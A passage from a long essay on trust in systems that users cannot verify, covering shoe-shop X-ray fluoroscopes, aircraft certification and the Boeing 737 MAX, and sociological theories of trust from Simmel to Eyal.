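A fluoroscope is an X-ray machine that produces a moving image on a glowing screen. During the First World War Jacob Lowe, a Boston doctor, used one to examine soldiers' feet without taking off their boots. He showed a version for shoe shops at a retailers' convention in 1920. By the early 1950s about 10,000 shoe-shop fluoroscopes were in use in the United States, 3,000 in the United Kingdom and 1,000 in Canada, according to *Shoe-Fitting Fluoroscope (ca. 1930-1940)*, a catalogue entry from ORAU's health-physics museum.

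The customer stood at a wooden cabinet and put both feet into an opening near the floor. The X-ray tube was directly underneath, behind a one-millimetre sheet of aluminium. X-rays passed up through the feet and shoes and made a screen glow greenish yellow. Three people, typically the child, a parent and the shop assistant, looked down through separate viewers and saw the bones of the feet inside the outline of the shoes. Most machines had a timer, usually set to 20 seconds.

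The shoe-shop fluoroscope gave a convincing **demonstration**, which here means showing a system at work so that people can judge it for themselves. A mother could watch her own child's toes wiggle, whereas patent-medicine buyers had to take a stranger's word. A radio advertisement for the Adrian fluoroscope promised "visual proof in a second" that the shoes fitted. *Shoe-Fitting Fluoroscope* (2025), an essay from the American museum The Henry Ford, argues that seeing for oneself created an illusion of objectivity.

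The image was real but poor evidence of fit, because it showed the foot from above and gave little idea of how tightly the leather pressed on the flesh or how the shoe would feel after a mile. Wisconsin 101, a state history project, found that articles in the shoe trade press seldom claimed that the machines improved fit. Instead, they recommended the machines as a "scientific" way to back up the salesman's advice and steer customers towards more expensive shoes. Smithsonian magazine's *Here's Looking at You, Kids* quotes O.C. Hartridge, who founded the British manufacturer Pedoscope, as writing in 1937 that the machine let a retailer "impress customers with the reliability of his service". Hartridge added that customers who insisted on the wrong shoes anyway had themselves to blame.

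Adults could already judge fit fairly well by walking around the shop. The fluoroscope added a picture that most of them needed the salesman to interpret.

The picture gave no reassurance that the machine was safe. X-rays are invisible and painless, and a machine that emits more of them makes the screen brighter. A very clear image was therefore, if anything, a slightly bad sign, as high speed was on a steamboat.

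### What the measurements showed

By the 1920s many X-ray pioneers had died from their exposure, and newspapers had reported the deaths. Data on the X-ray machines in shoe shops did not appear until the late 1940s. In 1946 the American Standards Association set a limit of 2 roentgens (R, a unit of X-ray exposure) to the feet per five-second viewing, and 12 viewings a year for a child. Investigators then began taking meters into the shops. They reported their results per second, per minute or per 20 seconds, so the table converts them to a five-second viewing.

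| Machines | Published reading at the feet | Exposure in five seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 American standard | 2 R per 5 seconds | 2 R |
| Detroit survey, 1948 | 16 to 75 R per minute | 1.3 to 6.3 R |
| Other late-1940s measurements | 7 to 14 R per 20 seconds | 1.8 to 3.5 R |
| Twelve machines, Charles Williams, 1949 | 0.5 to 5.8 R per second | 2.5 to 29 R |
| Modern British machines, 1956 | up to 4 R per minute | up to 0.3 R |

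Williams, of the Harvard School of Public Health, reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that all twelve machines he measured were over the limit. In Detroit, 43 of 200 machines could give excessive doses, according to Chronicle Illinois' *My feet don't glow in the dark, do yours?*. Customers had no way to tell which machines were unsafe.

The limit was based on five-second looks, but real visits were longer. On the weakest of Williams's machines, a child who tried on three pairs at 20 seconds each would have received 30 R in one afternoon, more than the 24 R the standard allowed in a year.

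Standards also tightened as scientists learned more. Weisberger (1957), in *Fluoroscopic X-Ray Shoe Fitting Devices*, quotes a 1955 recommendation that nobody under 18 should receive more than 1.5 R a year from normal activities. One five-second look at the maximum allowed by the 1946 standard would exceed that. Adrian had assured parents in its advertisements that its machine fully complied with the 1946 standard and had won a seal of commendation from *Parents' Magazine*.

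Nobody knows how many people the machines hurt. ORAU knows of no reported injuries to customers, though Healio's *The shoe-fitting fluoroscope* (2008) mentions case reports of skin burns and stunted bone growth. The clearest injuries were to people who worked with the machines. One saleswoman used hers 10 to 20 times a day for ten years and developed dermatitis of the hands, and a shoe model lost a leg after a radiation burn.

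Cancers caused by the X-rays would have been almost impossible to trace. If 1,000 customers would have developed a certain cancer anyway and the X-rays added 50 cases, no doctor could have picked out the 50. Shops also kept no records of who had been exposed. Weisberger saw that this largely protected shops from negligence claims, because victims had to prove that the machine had caused their illness and almost never could.

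### The trade's defence and the bans

In November 1949 Carter's Shoes of Whakatane, New Zealand, answered a press warning about the machines with a notice in the Bay of Plenty Beacon, *X-Ray In Shoe Fitting* (1949). The shop cited the worldwide reputation of the manufacturer, Philips, and the firm's statement that an X-ray burn would take 50 minutes of continuous exposure, whereas a fitting lasted at most 20 seconds. The claim about burns may well have been true, but it did not address the more serious worries about bone growth and cancer. Shop owners in Los Angeles said they kept their machines because parents demanded them, which was probably true after decades of advertising.

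The strongest case for the machines came from Britain, where the British Medical Association's journal endorsed them on the assumption that shops used a modern low-dose machine with a five-second timer and customers bought three or four pairs a year. At 4 R a minute, four five-second exposures total about 1.3 R, just inside even the strict American limit for children. But that total assumes only one exposure per pair. Weisberger described mothers visiting three or four shops in a day, assistants leaving the machine on for a minute, and children playing with it while the assistant fetched shoes.

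Someone would also have had to check that each shop's machine met the conditions. New York State's industrial safety division concluded that this required regular visits from specially qualified staff, who were "almost unattainable". Weisberger, who managed a shoe company in Cleveland while studying law, concluded that states should simply ban the machines, which had not made shoes fit any better.

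Pennsylvania was the first state to ban the machines, making them illegal in shoe shops after 1 February 1957. Healio and the Museum of Quackery's *Shoe Fitting X-Ray Device* both count 33 state bans by 1970. Wisconsin 101 gives 34 by 1960, which is hard to reconcile with the other two. There was never a national ban. Many shops gave up their machines before they had to, partly because insurers pressed them to and partly because the machines had begun to put customers off. *Baring the Sole* (Duffin and Hayter, 2000), the main history of the device, links the public's move from trust to fear with changing attitudes to radiation in general. Shoppers hadn't learned about the danger from using the machines.

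### Why one law took months and the other decades

Doctors warned about the elixir five weeks after it went on sale, and Congress acted within a year. Shoe-shop fluoroscopes were in use for nearly 30 years before anyone published measurements, and for about 37 years before a state banned them.

The two cases differed in more than the speed of the harm. Congress had argued about a new drug law for years and had settled most of the disputes by 1937, so the deaths added pressure to pass a bill that was already well advanced. The elixir also certainly killed 105 people, while the fluoroscope's toll may have been small. Some of the delay in acting on X-rays could reflect reasonable priorities.

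The history of medicines nevertheless suggests that the speed of the harm mattered a great deal. When Campbell asked for a stronger law in 1937, he listed other products that were already hurting people more gradually: dinitrophenol, a slimming drug that caused blindness; cinchophen, a painkiller that damaged the liver; and radium preparations. Their victims were scattered over several years, and Congress had not changed the law in response.

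Investigators can discover a slow harm early by measuring its cause instead of waiting for its effects. For the 1948 survey in Detroit, they needed a meter and permission to enter the shops, and they did not have to find any sick customers. The roentgen had been an international unit since 1928, so a city could have run much the same survey almost twenty years earlier.

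## Passenger aircraft, 1926–2020: inspection before mass trust, and its limits

Federal inspectors began examining American aircraft when hardly anyone travelled by air. The country's scheduled airlines carried about 5,800 passengers in 1926, or at most one American in 20,000. Mass travel by steamboat, by contrast, had begun before federal inspection. The aviation companies themselves had asked for inspection.

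### Why the makers wanted rules

After the First World War, the American government sold thousands of surplus training aircraft cheaply. Pilots known as barnstormers flew them from town to town, performing stunts and selling short rides. No federal law required a pilot to have a licence or an aircraft to be fit to fly. Johnson (2011), in *Taking Off*, a history of American aviation between the wars, describes frequent crashes that hurt or killed pilots, passengers and spectators. By 1926 many Americans had flown in an uninspected aircraft, though few had used one to travel.

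Crashes by careless itinerant pilots hurt the more careful established companies, because nervous travellers who read about them could easily conclude that all flying was dangerous. The industry's trade association counted 1,200 civilian aircraft in 1922, half of them run by established companies. According to Time's *Dangerous Gypsies*, those companies had 12 accidents that year, while itinerant pilots had 122. The association had an interest in that comparison, which also doesn't adjust for hours flown, but these problems are unlikely to account for a tenfold gap.

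Johnson found that aircraft makers hoped airworthiness certificates would exclude unsafe designs and give the public confidence in the rest. Airlines feared differing state laws and wanted the government to mark out air routes. They also had no liability insurance, as Downs notes in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*. In 1921 Secretary of Commerce Herbert Hoover called aviation "the only industry that favors having itself regulated by the federal government". Lee (1984), in *Herbert Hoover and the Development of Commercial Aviation, 1921–1926*, regards this as hyperbole, and boiler manufacturers had indeed campaigned for uniform rules twenty years earlier.

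The enthusiasm faded some years later, when aircraft were hard to sell and manufacturers asked the government to let student pilots take lessons without a permit or medical examination. Time's *The Industry* reports that they also wanted officials to resume inspecting and test-flying aircraft at the manufacturers' plants.

### What the 1926 Act set up

The U.S. *Air Commerce Act of 1926* required the Secretary of Commerce to register aircraft, rate their airworthiness, examine pilots, set traffic rules and investigate accidents. Before registering a new aircraft, the Secretary could demand full details of its design, the calculations behind it, and the materials and methods used to build it. Anyone refused a certificate could ask for a public hearing.

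The same section let the Secretary accept reports from "properly qualified persons" employed by the makers or owners. **Delegated certification**, in which a company's own staff do part of the regulator's checking, is therefore as old as federal certification of aircraft. In the steamboat Act of 1852, by contrast, Congress had put inspectors on a government salary.

The US Commerce Department's new Aeronautics Branch inspected its first aircraft, a Stinson Detroiter, on 7 December 1926. In March 1927 it issued the first type certificate, which approves a design rather than a single machine, to the Buhl Airster, a three-seat biplane. It had approved 287 designs by January 1930, according to *The First Federal Aviation Regulator*, a history by today's regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

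Congress had also told the Secretary to make the causes of accidents public, but the Branch kept its findings secret. In March 1931 an airliner crash in Kansas killed Knute Rockne, the most famous football coach in the country, and newspapers pressed the Branch to publish what it knew. Until it did, outsiders had little way to judge whether its certificates were reliable.

### Passengers and deaths

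AIA's *Aviation Facts and Figures, 1953* (1953), from the aircraft makers' trade association, reprints official figures for domestic scheduled airlines.

| Year | Passengers | Passenger deaths | Deaths per 100 million passenger-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1926 | 5,800 | not available | not available |
| 1930 | 384,500 | 24 | 28.6 |
| 1933 | 502,200 | 8 | 4.6 |
| 1936 | 931,700 | 44 | 10.1 |
| 1939 | 1,734,800 | 9 | 1.2 |
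| 1946 | 12,213,400 | 75 | 1.2 |
| 1952 | 25,019,700 | 46 | 0.4 |

Aircraft inspection clearly came before mass travel, but flying was also much more dangerous in that earlier period. People who flew in 1930 relied on inspected aircraft, yet at that year's fatality rate, a passenger on a 1,000-mile flight had about one chance in 3,500 of dying. By 1952, the chance was about one in 250,000.

Passengers did not wait for the risk to fall, and their number grew 66-fold between 1926 and 1930. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission credits Charles Lindbergh's solo flight to Paris in May 1927 with fuelling commercial aviation, although that flight was not evidence that airliners were safe. Other people stayed wary for longer. In July 1934 *Reader's Digest* ran an article called "Flying is Still Dangerous", and the death rate for 1936 was more than double that for 1933. Time's *Safety Upstairs*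 did not tell readers that airline passengers "should feel in good hands" until 1940, after a good year for safety in 1939.

It is impossible to tell from these figures how much of the improvement came from certification, because radio navigation, weather reports, better engines and better-trained crews arrived in the same years. Historians could compare steamboat explosion rates before and after an inspection law, but they have little basis for a similar comparison with American airlines, which barely existed before their own inspection law.

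### What a test flight can and can't show

FlightGlobal, an aviation magazine, attributes passengers' trust to the assumption that a certified aircraft has passed exhaustive tests. Many of these tests are very good. Engineers can verify a specific claim by bending a wing until it breaks, flying with one engine shut down, or timing how long a full cabin takes to empty.

Rare failures are much harder to test for. Under American and European guidance, any failure of an aircraft's systems that would cause a catastrophe should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Regulators reached this number by a rough calculation. They started from about one serious accident per million hours, attributed a tenth of those to the aircraft's systems, and divided that tenth among about a hundred assumed types of system failure, which gave one in a billion hours for each type.

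Suppose that engineers run a system for n hours and it never fails. If it has a constant failure rate of λ per hour, the probability of such a clean run is:

P(no failures in n hours) = e^(−λn)

The higher the true rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a run this clean would happen only 5% of the time:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 3,000 hours without a failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once per 1,000 hours. To say with the same confidence that it fails less than once per billion hours, they would need three billion hours without a failure. One aircraft flying day and night would take about 340,000 years to accumulate those hours, and a thousand aircraft would take about 340 years. If the system failed once during the test, the engineers would need about 4.7 billion hours in total.

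Specialists in software reliability have long accepted that there are limits to how much reliability anyone can demonstrate. At NASA, Butler and Finelli found in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that the usual statistical methods require impossible amounts of testing. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

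Even the 3/n bound holds only if the system stays the same during and after the test and people notice its failures. Hours flown with old software may be no evidence of how reliable new software is. If a backup sensor fails silently, engineers go on counting hours as failure-free when they are not.

The test must also resemble real use. De Havilland, the British maker of the first jet airliner, the Comet, pressurised a section of the cabin more than 15,000 times without a failure. But its engineers had earlier pumped the same section to a much higher pressure to prove its strength, which unintentionally made the metal more resistant to fatigue. In 1954 two Comets broke up in the air after about 1,290 and 900 pressurised flights.

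Engineers try to get round the problem with redundancy, which means fitting spares so that one part can fail safely. Suppose that two computers each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours, and engineers can test each computer separately in a feasible 300,000 hours. But if one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both, the pair will fail together about once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often. Butler and Finelli doubted that anyone could show by experiment that separately written programs fail independently at such low rates. The sociologist John Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, makes a similar case about redundancy in general. In June 1982, all four engines of a British Airways 747 stopped over Indonesia because they had sucked in the same volcanic ash, though the crew were able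 to restart them.

### Downer's argument and the engineers' reply

If nobody can test for one failure in a billion hours, regulators must certify airliners on some other basis. In *Watching the Watchmaker* (2009), Downer studies how the FAA approves new designs and why it leaves so much of the work to manufacturers. Downer thinks the main difficulty is that deciding whether a test is realistic, or whether two systems are really independent, takes judgement that comes from working on the design. He considers this more fundamental than the usual explanation, a shortage of staff or money. Much of the knowledge involved is tacit, so the people who have it could not fully write it down. *Trust and technology*, a version of the same argument, concludes that regulators delegate the technical questions and assess whether the people who answer them deserve trust.

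Airliners are nevertheless extremely reliable, and Downer (2016), in *The Aviation Paradox*, explains how the industry can know that without being able to test for it. Airlines fly thousands of similar aircraft for decades, investigators study the crashes, and makers correct what went wrong. Makers also change their designs slowly, which Downer calls "innovative restraint", so the experience stays relevant to the next model. Nuclear reactors lack this advantage because there are far fewer of them and they vary more.

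Engineers who defend certification would say that Downer takes the billion hours too literally. The figure is a design target that nobody claims to have measured, and it leads engineers to consider what would happen if each part failed. Official guidance also calls for designs in which no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure seems. An examiner can check this by studying the drawings and switching parts off, without 340,000 years of testing. Ladkin (2005), a specialist in system safety, goes further than most and advises engineers to give up claims of ultra-low failure rates that they cannot demonstrate.

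Aviation's record supports the engineers' confidence in the result. American airlines had 17 fatal accidents in 1960 while flying 1.1 billion miles, and 8 from 2006 to 2010 while flying 39 billion, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data*. Fatal accidents per mile therefore fell by almost 99%. Worldwide, a passenger's risk of death on a scheduled flight roughly halved every ten years for five decades, reaching one in 13.7 million boardings in 2018–2022, according to research by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT reported in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Steady Improvement*. Cirium's *Flying safer than ever*, which counts deaths per passenger carried, also shows large gains in each decade since the 1990s.

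The record doesn't verify the billion-hour figure for any one design, though. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 200 years to accumulate three billion hours. Service experience can still support much stronger claims than test flights can.

Restraint can't explain everything either, because airliners have acquired jet engines, computerised controls and carbon-fibre wings since 1950, and the risk has kept falling. Makers did introduce many of these changes gradually, often after years of military use. Downer's account seems most useful for predicting that trouble will come from a new feature in an aircraft that people judge by its predecessors. The Boeing 737 MAX, unlike the obviously novel Comet, looked like a familiar aircraft.

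### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967 and approved the MAX in March 2017 as an amendment to the same type certificate. Under this procedure, a manufacturer has to show that significant changes meet current standards, but much of the rest of the aircraft can stay under older ones. This is reasonable because decades of safe flying are better evidence about an unchanged part than any new test.

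Boeing also had a financial reason to keep the changes small. Airlines could move their existing 737 pilots to the MAX after a short computer course. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training.

The MAX had larger engines, which Boeing mounted further forward and higher on the wing. In some steep manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up, so Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which tilted part of the tail to bring the nose down. The first version acted only when two kinds of sensor both registered an extreme manoeuvre. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, let it move the tail about four times as far, and removed the need for one of the two kinds of sensor. From then on, one faulty sensor on the nose could set MCAS off repeatedly.

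That happened on Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. It happened again on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The Lion Air pilots' manual did not describe MCAS because the FAA had agreed to Boeing's request to leave it out. The FAA specialists who agreed did not know how powerful the software had become.

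Boeing had done much of the checking itself. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated nearly nine-tenths of the project's certification plans to the company, where authorised employees, chosen and paid by Boeing, acted on the FAA's behalf. In an internal survey that year, about four in ten of these employees reported undue pressure. A panel of regulators from ten jurisdictions later found that Boeing had not evaluated MCAS as one complete function in its documents, and that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

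Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would recognise a false activation and correct it within a few seconds. On that assumption the failure was not catastrophic, so the rules allowed the software to depend on a single sensor. Engineers could have found this mistake despite the 3/n limit by putting ordinary airline crews in a simulator, telling them nothing about MCAS, and failing one sensor. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic.

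Applying the certification method properly meant judging how pilots would behave and how serious a failure was, and the FAA had left those judgements largely to Boeing, which had a great deal to lose from the answer. Defenders of certification can fairly argue that the method would have worked if people had applied it properly. But the arrangement Downer describes, in which a regulator assesses people instead of technology, has a weakness, because the regulator needs to notice when those people stop deserving trust. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury acquitted the only one who stood trial.

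The certificate was by then poor evidence about the MCAS software. Earlier 737s had flown for half a century, but none of them carried MCAS in its final form, so the software had no service record when the MAX began flying passengers. The MAX fleet had two fatal crashes in roughly half a million flights, or about four per million. Barnett and Reig Torra's figures for flying in general in 2018–2022 include both crashes and are still the best they found for any period, so a passenger who looked only at those figures would have missed the problem.

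After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency told pilots how to respond to the fault and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, two days after China did.

The MAX returned to service in the United States late in 2020. MCAS now compares readings from two sensors and cannot keep reactivating as it once did, and pilots must train for it in a simulator. That December, Congress gave the FAA a say in which Boeing employees may act on its behalf, and barred the agency from delegating checks on critical new features until it has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will react.

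## Sociologists explain trust in systems, 1900–1996

Passengers who boarded a Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 relied on its MCAS software without having heard of it or knowing who had checked it. Since 1900, sociologists have tried to explain how people rely on such systems calmly, and usually without thinking about it. They have mostly argued from everyday observation, with few measurements, but their theories have different implications for when people will trust a system that nobody has verified and what would make them stop.

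### Between knowledge and ignorance

The German sociologist Georg Simmel thought that trust depends on knowing a person only partly, since complete knowledge would make trust unnecessary and complete ignorance would give no reason for it. Simmel thought that modern life pushes people towards such partial knowledge, because city-dwellers know a little about many people, while villagers knew a few neighbours well.

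Simmel's main example, in *The Philosophy of Money* (1900), was money. A shopkeeper who takes a gold coin could have the metal tested, but she almost never does. She trusts the government that issued the coin and trusts that other people will later accept it at the same value. Simmel cited Maltese coins with the Latin motto *non aes sed fides*, "not copper but trust".

In the encyclopedia entry *Trust*, Frederiksen (2017) finds several elements in Simmel's account. People expect the world to carry on much as before, which Simmel called a weak form of inductive knowledge. They also use incomplete information to form hypotheses about how others will behave. Simmel added an element of almost religious faith, which may rest on reasons but goes beyond them.

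The inductive part of trust, which rests on past experience, is weak. By the method engineers use for test flights, a traveller who had made ten safe steamboat trips could say with 95% confidence only that the risk of disaster was below about one in four per trip. The evidence is also one-sided, because only travellers who survived could draw on their experience.

If Simmel was right, trust without assurance should be common wherever people have had a few good experiences and can see that others are still taking part. It should collapse when they stop expecting others to take part. This happens in a bank run, when depositors withdraw their money because others are withdrawing theirs. A run can ruin a sound bank, so depositors' loss of trust may be as poor a guide to the bank's quality as their trust was.

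### Trust as a way of simplifying the future

The sociologist Niklas Luhmann argued in a short book of 1968, now the first half of *Trust and Power* (Luhmann, 2017), that trust reduces complexity. The future holds far more possibilities than anyone can prepare for, and a person who trusts acts as if most of them will not happen. A merchant in 1850 who trusted steamboats could do business in New Orleans without spending most of his time testing boilers.

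The merchant would still watch for trouble. Esposito (2024), a sociologist who draws on Luhmann, explains in *The Dilemma of Trust in the Risk Society* that people who trust monitor their own trust and deal with the facts only indirectly. A bank's customer notices whether the cash machine works and whether newspapers report worries about the bank, rather than examining its loans. This takes him almost no effort, but he may learn about bad loans very late.

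Trust should therefore hold fairly steady while hidden faults accumulate, then drop suddenly after an event that people treat as a warning. Luhmann's example of such an event was the discovery that scientists had falsified their data. But he gave no rule for telling in advance which events will have this effect. Dozens of highly visible steamboat explosions did not stop people from travelling. Regulators grounded the MAX after two crashes, so the grounding shows little about what passengers would have done.

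Twenty years after the book, Luhmann refined the theory in an essay. Luhmann (2000), in *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, which first appeared in 1988, separates three attitudes that people often call trust:

- **Familiarity** is taking the known world for granted.
- **Confidence** is expecting things to go well without considering any alternative, as when people leave home each morning without a weapon.
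- **Trust** is choosing to take a risk that one could have avoided, as when parents hire a babysitter or someone buys a used car.

People who lose out after showing confidence blame something outside themselves, whereas people whose trust goes wrong also regret their own choice.

Many western settlers in 1825 had no other practical way to travel, so their attitude to steamboats was probably closer to confidence than to trust. The man who got off the *Moselle* because the steam pressure seemed too high had started to treat the trip as a choice. By 1988 Luhmann thought taking part in large systems such as the economy requires confidence rather than trust, since nobody can really opt out. People still use his earlier term, "system trust".

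Luhmann also reserved the word "trust" for cases in which the possible harm is greater than the hoped-for benefit. Otherwise, he argued, people could simply calculate. The American sociologist James Coleman thought that they calculate anyway. In Coleman's model, which Frederiksen summarises, a person trusts if

p ÷ (1 − p) > L ÷ G

where p is the probability that the trust will turn out to be justified, L is the potential loss and G is the potential gain. An airline passenger on a 1,000-mile flight in 1930 had about one chance in 3,500 of dying, so the left-hand side was about 3,500. Flying made sense only for someone who considered death less than 3,500 times as bad as a long train journey. Few people would have bought a ticket on those terms, and hardly any passengers knew the odds. Coleman's formula is more useful for showing what users of an opaque system would need to find out than for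 explaining what they do.

In his 1968 book, Luhmann gave two reasons why people trust a system whose staff they have never met. They see that everyone else trusts it, and they assume that it has its own controls, run by specialists who would notice if something went wrong.

Both are sensible assumptions that can fail without users noticing. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people use a system and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of checking it properly. The probability that nobody has checked it is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. Anyone who saw how many people used the system would probably guess a much lower figure. If seeing so many users makes each person half as likely to check, the probability rises to about 61%.

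Controls inside the system can weaken too, as they did at Boeing. Passengers could not see this, so they had no reason to lose trust. Later critics of auditing argued that some controls are little more than rituals.

*Trust is a Verb!* (Eyal, Au and Capotescu, 2024) raises the broader objection that showing society needs trust does not explain why people trust one thing and not another, or why some distrust what their neighbours trust. Luhmann's theory explains why people on the rivers had to trust something, but it does much less to explain why they trusted a fast boat.

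### Trust among strangers in America

In 1986 the American sociologist Lynne Zucker examined how societies produce trust, using the United States from 1840 to 1920 as a case study. Zucker defined trust as a set of expectations "shared by all those involved in an exchange" (quoted in Möllering 2005, *Understanding Trust from the Perspective of Sociological Neoinstitutionalism*).

Such expectations can come from past dealings, as when a farmer has sold to the same miller for twenty years, or from shared traits, as when a lender trusts members of his own church. They can also come from institutions, such as a profession that licenses its members, which let strangers deal with each other.

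Zucker argued that mass immigration, migration within the country and frequent business failures had disrupted the older sources of trust. In 1910 about one American resident in seven had been born abroad, and many of the rest had moved far from home. A shopkeeper in a new town could not base his trust in suppliers on long acquaintance or a shared church. Trust came to depend more on large organisations with fixed rules, professional credentials, regulation, and intermediaries such as banks and insurers. People could now buy some of this trust, for example by paying for a qualification or an insurance policy.

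The licensing of steamboat engineers and the growth of boiler insurance fit this quite well. Sellers learned to imitate both the older and newer kinds of trust. The invitation to write to Mrs Pinkham offered customers a personal acquaintance, while the serial numbers on medicine packages after 1906 looked like an institution's approval.

Zucker's historical evidence suggests but can't prove that immigration created the demand for licences and insurance. Railways, factories and national markets grew in the same decades, and they might have created that demand even without immigration.

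An institution can also create false shared expectations, as the lax steamboat certificates of 1838 did. In Zucker's theory, this kind of trust survives a single disappointment, but distrust spreads when people suspect the same thing could happen in other dealings. A story about one lazy inspector might therefore have done little damage, but news that every inspector depended on owners for his fees would have made all the certificates suspect.

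Möllering points out that when an institution helps strangers trust each other, people also have to trust the institution itself. A patient who trusts a doctor because of her licence is also trusting the licensing board. He has probably never thought about the board, and he knows even less about it than about the doctor.

### The cheerful cabin crew

In *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990), the British sociologist Anthony Giddens examines how ordinary people come into contact with these distant institutions. He uses the term **expert systems** for the bodies of technical and professional knowledge that organise much of daily life. (The AI programs of the same name are unrelated.) A driver relies on the people who designed the car, the road and the traffic lights. When he parks at the airport and boards a plane, he enters other expert systems that he understands even less.

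This kind of ignorance may not be unique to modern life. A reader of The Society Pages, a sociology website, responded to an essay on Giddens by pointing out that people did not understand water wheels or longbows either. A medieval miller, however, could often complain in person to the man who had built his wheel, which an airline passenger cannot do with the people who wrote the flight software.

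Giddens called the places where lay people meet a system's representatives **access points**, and he used **facework** for trust that depends on meeting someone in person. Through facework, staff can make an impersonal system seem reliable. Giddens suggested that a cabin crew's calm good cheer probably reassures passengers as much as any statistics about air safety. He also noticed that professionals keep much of their work out of sight, partly because customers who watched it would see hesitation and mistakes.

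Facework at an access point is evidence that a system is sound only if the staff behave differently when it is unsound. The pilots' manual for the MAX did not mention MCAS, so a crew had no reason to be less cheerful on a dangerous aircraft than on a safe one. Passengers might learn of a storm ahead or an engine fire from the crew's manner, but they could not learn of a fault in the software that way.

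Giddens's theory implies that people will trust an unverified system if its representatives seem competent and honest, and that a rude or evasive representative can damage trust in a system that works well. He also recognised other grounds for trust, including the experience that such systems usually work and the agencies that license aircraft and other machines. These are better grounds than a representative's manner, though most people have to take the agencies on trust as well.

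### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

Brian Wynne, a sociologist of science at Lancaster University, thought Giddens had mistaken dependence for trust. Much of his evidence came from interviews with hill farmers in Cumbria, in the north-west of England.

After the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in April 1986, rain brought radioactive caesium down on the Cumbrian fells. In June the British government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected area. Officials expected the ban to last about three weeks, because caesium binds to clay and plants then stop absorbing it. But the fells have acid, peaty soil, so the grass kept absorbing the caesium and the sheep kept eating it. The government extended the ban indefinitely and lifted the last restrictions only in 2012.

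The farmers watched the scientists at work and found several reasons for doubt. Some advice, such as feeding the sheep straw, showed little knowledge of hill farming. In one experiment, researchers fenced sheep into plots to test whether a clay mineral would reduce contamination. Farmers warned that fell sheep do badly in enclosures, and the researchers later abandoned the trial. One farmer described a day of testing when 13 or 14 sheep failed, but only three failed when the tester measured them again.

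Many farmers also suspected some of the caesium came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear site, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. Officials insisted it came from Chernobyl. Scientists later accepted that about half of it was older, from sources including weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

The farmers nevertheless did what the officials told them, because they could not sell a sheep without the officials' clearance. From their behaviour alone, they might have seemed to trust the government's scientists. In *May the Sheep Safely Graze?* (1996), Wynne argued that people often act "as if" they trusted experts because they depend on them, an idea that Knowles and Richards later applied to AI. He thought the public had always been ambivalent about experts, and that sociologists had mistaken the absence of open protest for trust.

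Hill farmers are not typical members of the public. They knew more than the scientists about sheep and local land, they were losing money, and they had lived next to a nuclear site for decades. A shopper in London who bought lamb that summer had much less basis for judging the official advice. Wynne showed that people can follow official advice while distrusting it for good reason, but not how often this happens elsewhere.

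Giddens and Luhmann had partly recognised this. Giddens wrote of "tacit acceptance of circumstances in which other alternatives are largely foreclosed", and Luhmann of confidence that people cannot avoid. Still, Wynne's account leads to a different expectation about what would make people stop using a system. A scandal may drive away people who trust it, but those who only depend on it will complain and stay until they have an alternative.

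### Trusting as something people do

Eyal and colleagues came to doubt surveys of trust after conducting one. In 2022 they asked 382 Americans who had had COVID-19, of whom 334 had Long COVID, to rate sources of information from 1 to 5. "My doctor" averaged 3.88, second only to "my own research" at 4.18. But 79% of respondents described bad experiences with doctors, and many said that doctors had "gaslit" them, making them doubt their own symptoms.

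Eyal and colleagues conclude that the high rating was badly misleading. That seems too strong, because some patients had gone through several bad doctors before finding one they believed. They may have meant that one by "my doctor", in which case both answers were accurate. The respondents also came mainly from online patient groups and were unusually well educated. Still, the ratings alone would not have shown how angry these patients were.

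Eyal and colleagues propose studying trusting as a skilled activity. In their interviews with 91 Long COVID patients, the patients worked hard to show that they were neither gullible nor paranoid. They compared several sources, looked for patients with the same odd symptoms and paid attention to timing. One woman had read that a dormant Epstein–Barr virus might cause Long COVID. The theory appealed to her because she had caught the virus when she was young, but the research was contradictory. Then she met other women online with the same history, and a blood test showed very strong signs of the virus.

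She considered the test conclusive. But as Eyal and colleagues note, a high result was unsurprising in someone known to have had the infection. She would probably have got much the same result if the theory were false, so it was weak evidence. Her method let her defend her trust to other people, but it did not show that the theory was correct.

Trust also depended on the order of events. After a long search, the same woman found a doctor who listened for 15 minutes and then told her to put away her notebook and let the doctor handle the problem. She found this a great relief. Eyal and colleagues argue that the same words would have failed earlier in the appointment, or earlier in her illness. In a previous study, they followed the 100 most active users of a COVID-19 forum. Users who began by citing scientific papers got a poor reception, however good the papers were, while those who first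 shared their own experiences could cite papers later and win approval.

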